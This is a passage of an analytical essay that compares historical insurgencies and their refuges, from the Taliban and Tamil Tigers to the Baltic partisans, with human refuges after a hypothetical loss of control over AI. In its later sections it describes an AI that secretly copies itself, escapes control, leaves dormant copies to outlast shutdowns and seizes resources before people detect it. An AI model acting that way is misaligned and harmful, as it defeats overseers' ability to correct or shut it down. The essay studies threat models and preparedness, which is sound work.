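Jadoon makes a similar argument about the Afghan Taliban's current conflict with Pakistan. The Taliban learned to endure losses and wait for the enemy to withdraw. She argues that this worked against distant powers, and that the popular picture of Afghanistan as a "graveyard of empires" leaves out how much Pakistan helped. Pakistan is now the enemy, and it will always be next door. It has an army of 600,000 and controls roughly 40 per cent of Afghanistan's customs revenue. The Taliban also have more to lose now that they are a government with income and buildings to protect.

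Pakistan could still give up the fight while staying where it is, and Jadoon accepts that Pakistan's attacks may unite the Taliban. In March 2026, she thought the most likely near-term outcome was a long, low-level conflict. The intermittent air strikes in the months since fit that forecast, and neither side has yet given up.

The Pakistani Taliban have faced a permanent opponent for much longer, since they are fighting the Pakistani state in its own country. Jadoon cites an analysis of 615 member profiles from the group's own publications, in which commanders were especially likely to have moved across the border. By its own count, the group carried out 282 attacks in 2021 and more than 1,700 in 2024. Those figures are propaganda, but the violence clearly increased. Shelter in Afghanistan has helped the group recover from a major Pakistani offensive begun in 2014, but the group is still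 far from ruling Pakistan.

RAND's study of 89 insurgencies also gives little support to the idea that insurgents win simply by outlasting a government. Of the 12 finished insurgencies that lasted more than 20 years, governments won seven and insurgents three. That is a small sample, and RAND calls the link between time and outcome weak. But RAND also found widespread impatience among the outside powers that help governments fight insurgents. Those powers can leave the war, which a government fighting in its own country usually can't do.

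The Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state for Sri Lanka's Tamil minority, fought both kinds of opponent. India sheltered them at first. Gokhale (2014) describes in *Extract from my 2009 book Sri Lanka* how India's foreign intelligence service began arming and training Tamil groups in 1983, after a massacre of Tamils in Colombo. Meanwhile, the Indian government arranged talks between moderate Tamil parties and Sri Lanka's president.

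In 1987 India changed course and sent peacekeeping troops to Sri Lanka, where they were soon fighting the Tigers. More than 1,000 Indian soldiers died, and the last troops left in March 1990. The Tigers had outlasted a foreign army, much as the Afghans had a year earlier.

The Tigers then lost their refuge in India by assassinating Rajiv Gandhi, who had sent the troops when he was India's prime minister. A Tiger suicide bomber killed him in May 1991. Gokhale thinks the assassination ended any chance of getting India back on their side. Singh writes in *Lessons from Sri Lanka's Just Concluded Civil War* that a base in India had always been critical to the Tigers because Sri Lanka is an island, and that their support in India dwindled after the killing. Singh finds the decision to kill Gandhi inexplicable, since the Indian troops had already left and were very unlikely to return.

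The Tigers fought on for 18 years from territory they held in Sri Lanka, with weapons arriving by sea. The government cut that supply line too, destroying as many as nine Tiger supply ships between March and October 2007, according to RSIS (2009), a research school in Singapore. It also took great care to keep India on its side. The Tigers had already lost many of their eastern fighters when a senior commander broke away in 2004. Sri Lanka continued its final offensive despite protests from foreign governments, and in May 2009 the army overran the Tigers' last strip of coast and killed their leader. A United Nations panel later said it could not rule out as many as 40,000 civilian deaths in the final months.

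RAND's study, which went to press soon afterwards, predicted that at least one splinter group would keep fighting or go into hiding. No Tamil group has since revived the war.

The Baltic partisans had no host state, since the Soviet Union controlled every country on their land borders. When the Soviet army reoccupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1944, tens of thousands of people took to the forests, and Lithuania alone had about 30,000 armed partisans at the peak. Sweden, across the sea, took in about 30,000 Baltic refugees, but in January 1946 it handed over to the Soviet Union roughly 150 Baltic soldiers who had served in the German army. British intelligence later landed agents by boat, but Soviet intelligence had penetrated the operation and caught most of them.

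Many Baltic partisans hoped that the West would soon go to war with the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders regarded the Baltic countries as their own territory and did not intend to leave. In March 1949 they deported more than 90,000 people from the three countries, many from the farms that had fed the partisans. Organised resistance had ended by about 1953. The lack of a host state can't explain the whole defeat, because the partisans also had little outside help and faced an unusually ruthless state.

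An insurgency can still beat an opponent that has nowhere to go if the opponent's own forces stop fighting. In Cuba in 1958, Fidel Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters against an army of at least 30,000. RAND places the turning point that summer, when the army's last big offensive failed and its soldiers began deserting and changing sides in large numbers. An AI that relied on human police and technicians might lose them in the same way, though its own copies would be much less likely to desert.

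### An enemy that need not rule anyone

All these governments wanted something from the people they were fighting. Even Stalin needed people to work Lithuania's farms. The superpowers wanted an Afghan state that could run the country, so they needed Afghan officials and soldiers, and killing civilians made both harder to recruit.

An AI might want only land and electricity. It would then have no reason to govern people, win them over or station troops in their villages. It could remove them from the places it wanted and ignore everyone else. Public opinion or a change of leader would not restrain it either. This objection is an inference, but a serious one, because the Afghans won by exploiting limits that such an AI would not have.

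The objection is strongest if the AI is the kind Vermeer considers in his study for RAND, which can survive without people to maintain it and can act in the physical world as well as on networks. Even that AI might leave people alone if they stayed quiet in a place it didn't want, but staying quiet would not weaken it.

### While the AI can still be weakened

An AI would probably not start out with that much independence. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five things an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. He describes a short period in which a capable AI has escaped human control but still depends on computers that people can identify. After that, it may have built spares or spread to millions of ordinary devices.

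*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical AI at about this stage. It secretly copies itself over the internet, its developers notice, and some of their employees warn the public. An AI no cleverer than its opponents would be in a difficult position once they knew about it, because it would still need computers and electricity, which people could cut off.

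Attempts to contain an AI may fail if it gains control of significant resources before people detect the danger, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. A refuge that took a year to organise might therefore be ready too late to help.

Vermeer doubts that people could reliably stop an AI once it had spread around the world. He considers electromagnetic pulses, a worldwide internet shutdown, and AI programs designed to fight the rogue one. He finds the last of these the most promising, but they are speculative and people might lose control of them too. He recommends that governments plan together before any crisis and, above all, prevent one.

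Other RAND work is more optimistic about preparing in advance. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper which argues that engineers could design practical safeguards for vital infrastructure, even against an AI much more capable than people. The two views are compatible, since infrastructure may be easier to protect beforehand than to win back.

Vermeer also points out that an internet shutdown could stop an AI from spreading but would not remove the copies already running. People would have to find and delete those copies without using the internet themselves. Surviving groups that had already learned to work by radio and courier would have a head start if they included people who understood the machines.

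That expertise is easy to lose. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and nearly all the experienced staff had left. Relearning the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, even though the country was rich and its weapons plants were not under attack. A few hundred people in hiding could hardly preserve all the skills needed to run a power grid or a chip factory, so they would have to decide early which ones to teach.

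### Recovering control or preserving people

Gruetzemacher uses a definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report to divide loss-of-control disasters into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. He thinks planning a response makes sense only for the first type. Work on the second has to happen beforehand and should aim to make fewer disasters irreversible, for example by giving power stations physical off-switches that no software can override.

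His paper is about emergency planning, but his distinction also applies to refuges. If people can still regain control, a refuge can protect those who will do it; otherwise, it can only keep people alive. The comparison below is an inference from that distinction.

| | Refuge for recovering control | Refuge for preserving people |
|---|---|---|
| Who most needs to be there | Engineers, grid operators, soldiers, officials | Families, farmers, doctors, teachers |
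| Contact with outsiders | Enough to plan joint action | As little as possible |
| Attacks on the AI | Necessary | A danger to everyone inside |
| How long it must last | Months or a few years | Decades or longer |

Pakistan's border region served both purposes in the 1980s, when millions of refugees lived close to the fighters' camps. That was possible because the Soviet Union limited its attacks on Pakistan. An AI might not limit its attacks, in which case fighters and families would be safer apart. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI has a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a refuge that launches attacks and a 2 per cent chance of finding one that stays silent. The chance of still being hidden after ten years is 11 per cent for the fighters' refuge and 82 per cent for the silent one. By 50 years, the silent refuge's chance has fallen to 36 per cent.

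People in a refuge probably wouldn't know whether the AI could still be beaten. They could waste the only period in which it was vulnerable by giving up too early, or reveal the last safe places by fighting on after it had become unbeatable. Keeping some groups hidden while others fought would be a reasonable hedge, provided the fighters did not know where the hidden groups were.

The two kinds of refuge could also help each other. The most drastic response Gruetzemacher considers is shutting down power and industry on a huge scale, which could cut off medicine, food and water for billions of people. He argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they believe society can survive it. Communities that could feed themselves without electricity would make that choice a little less frightening. They might have to do so for a long time because, he warns, an AI could leave dormant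 copies and restart when the power came back.

He also thinks a recovery should preserve continuity of government and leave people free to change course later. A refuge that saved engineers but no legitimate officials might therefore end with a small armed group in charge of whatever was left.

The Baltic countries show what preserving people can achieve after resistance has failed. Refugees kept their languages and institutions going abroad, and the United States never recognised the Soviet annexation. Estonian exiles maintained a government until 1992, when it handed its credentials to the president of a newly independent Estonia. The Soviet Union had weakened for reasons other than the exiles' efforts, nearly 40 years after the last organised partisans were defeated. An AI might never weaken in that way, and Gruetzemacher expects the irreversible cases to last indefinitely. In those cases,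 people in a refuge would have to plan for their grandchildren to live there too.
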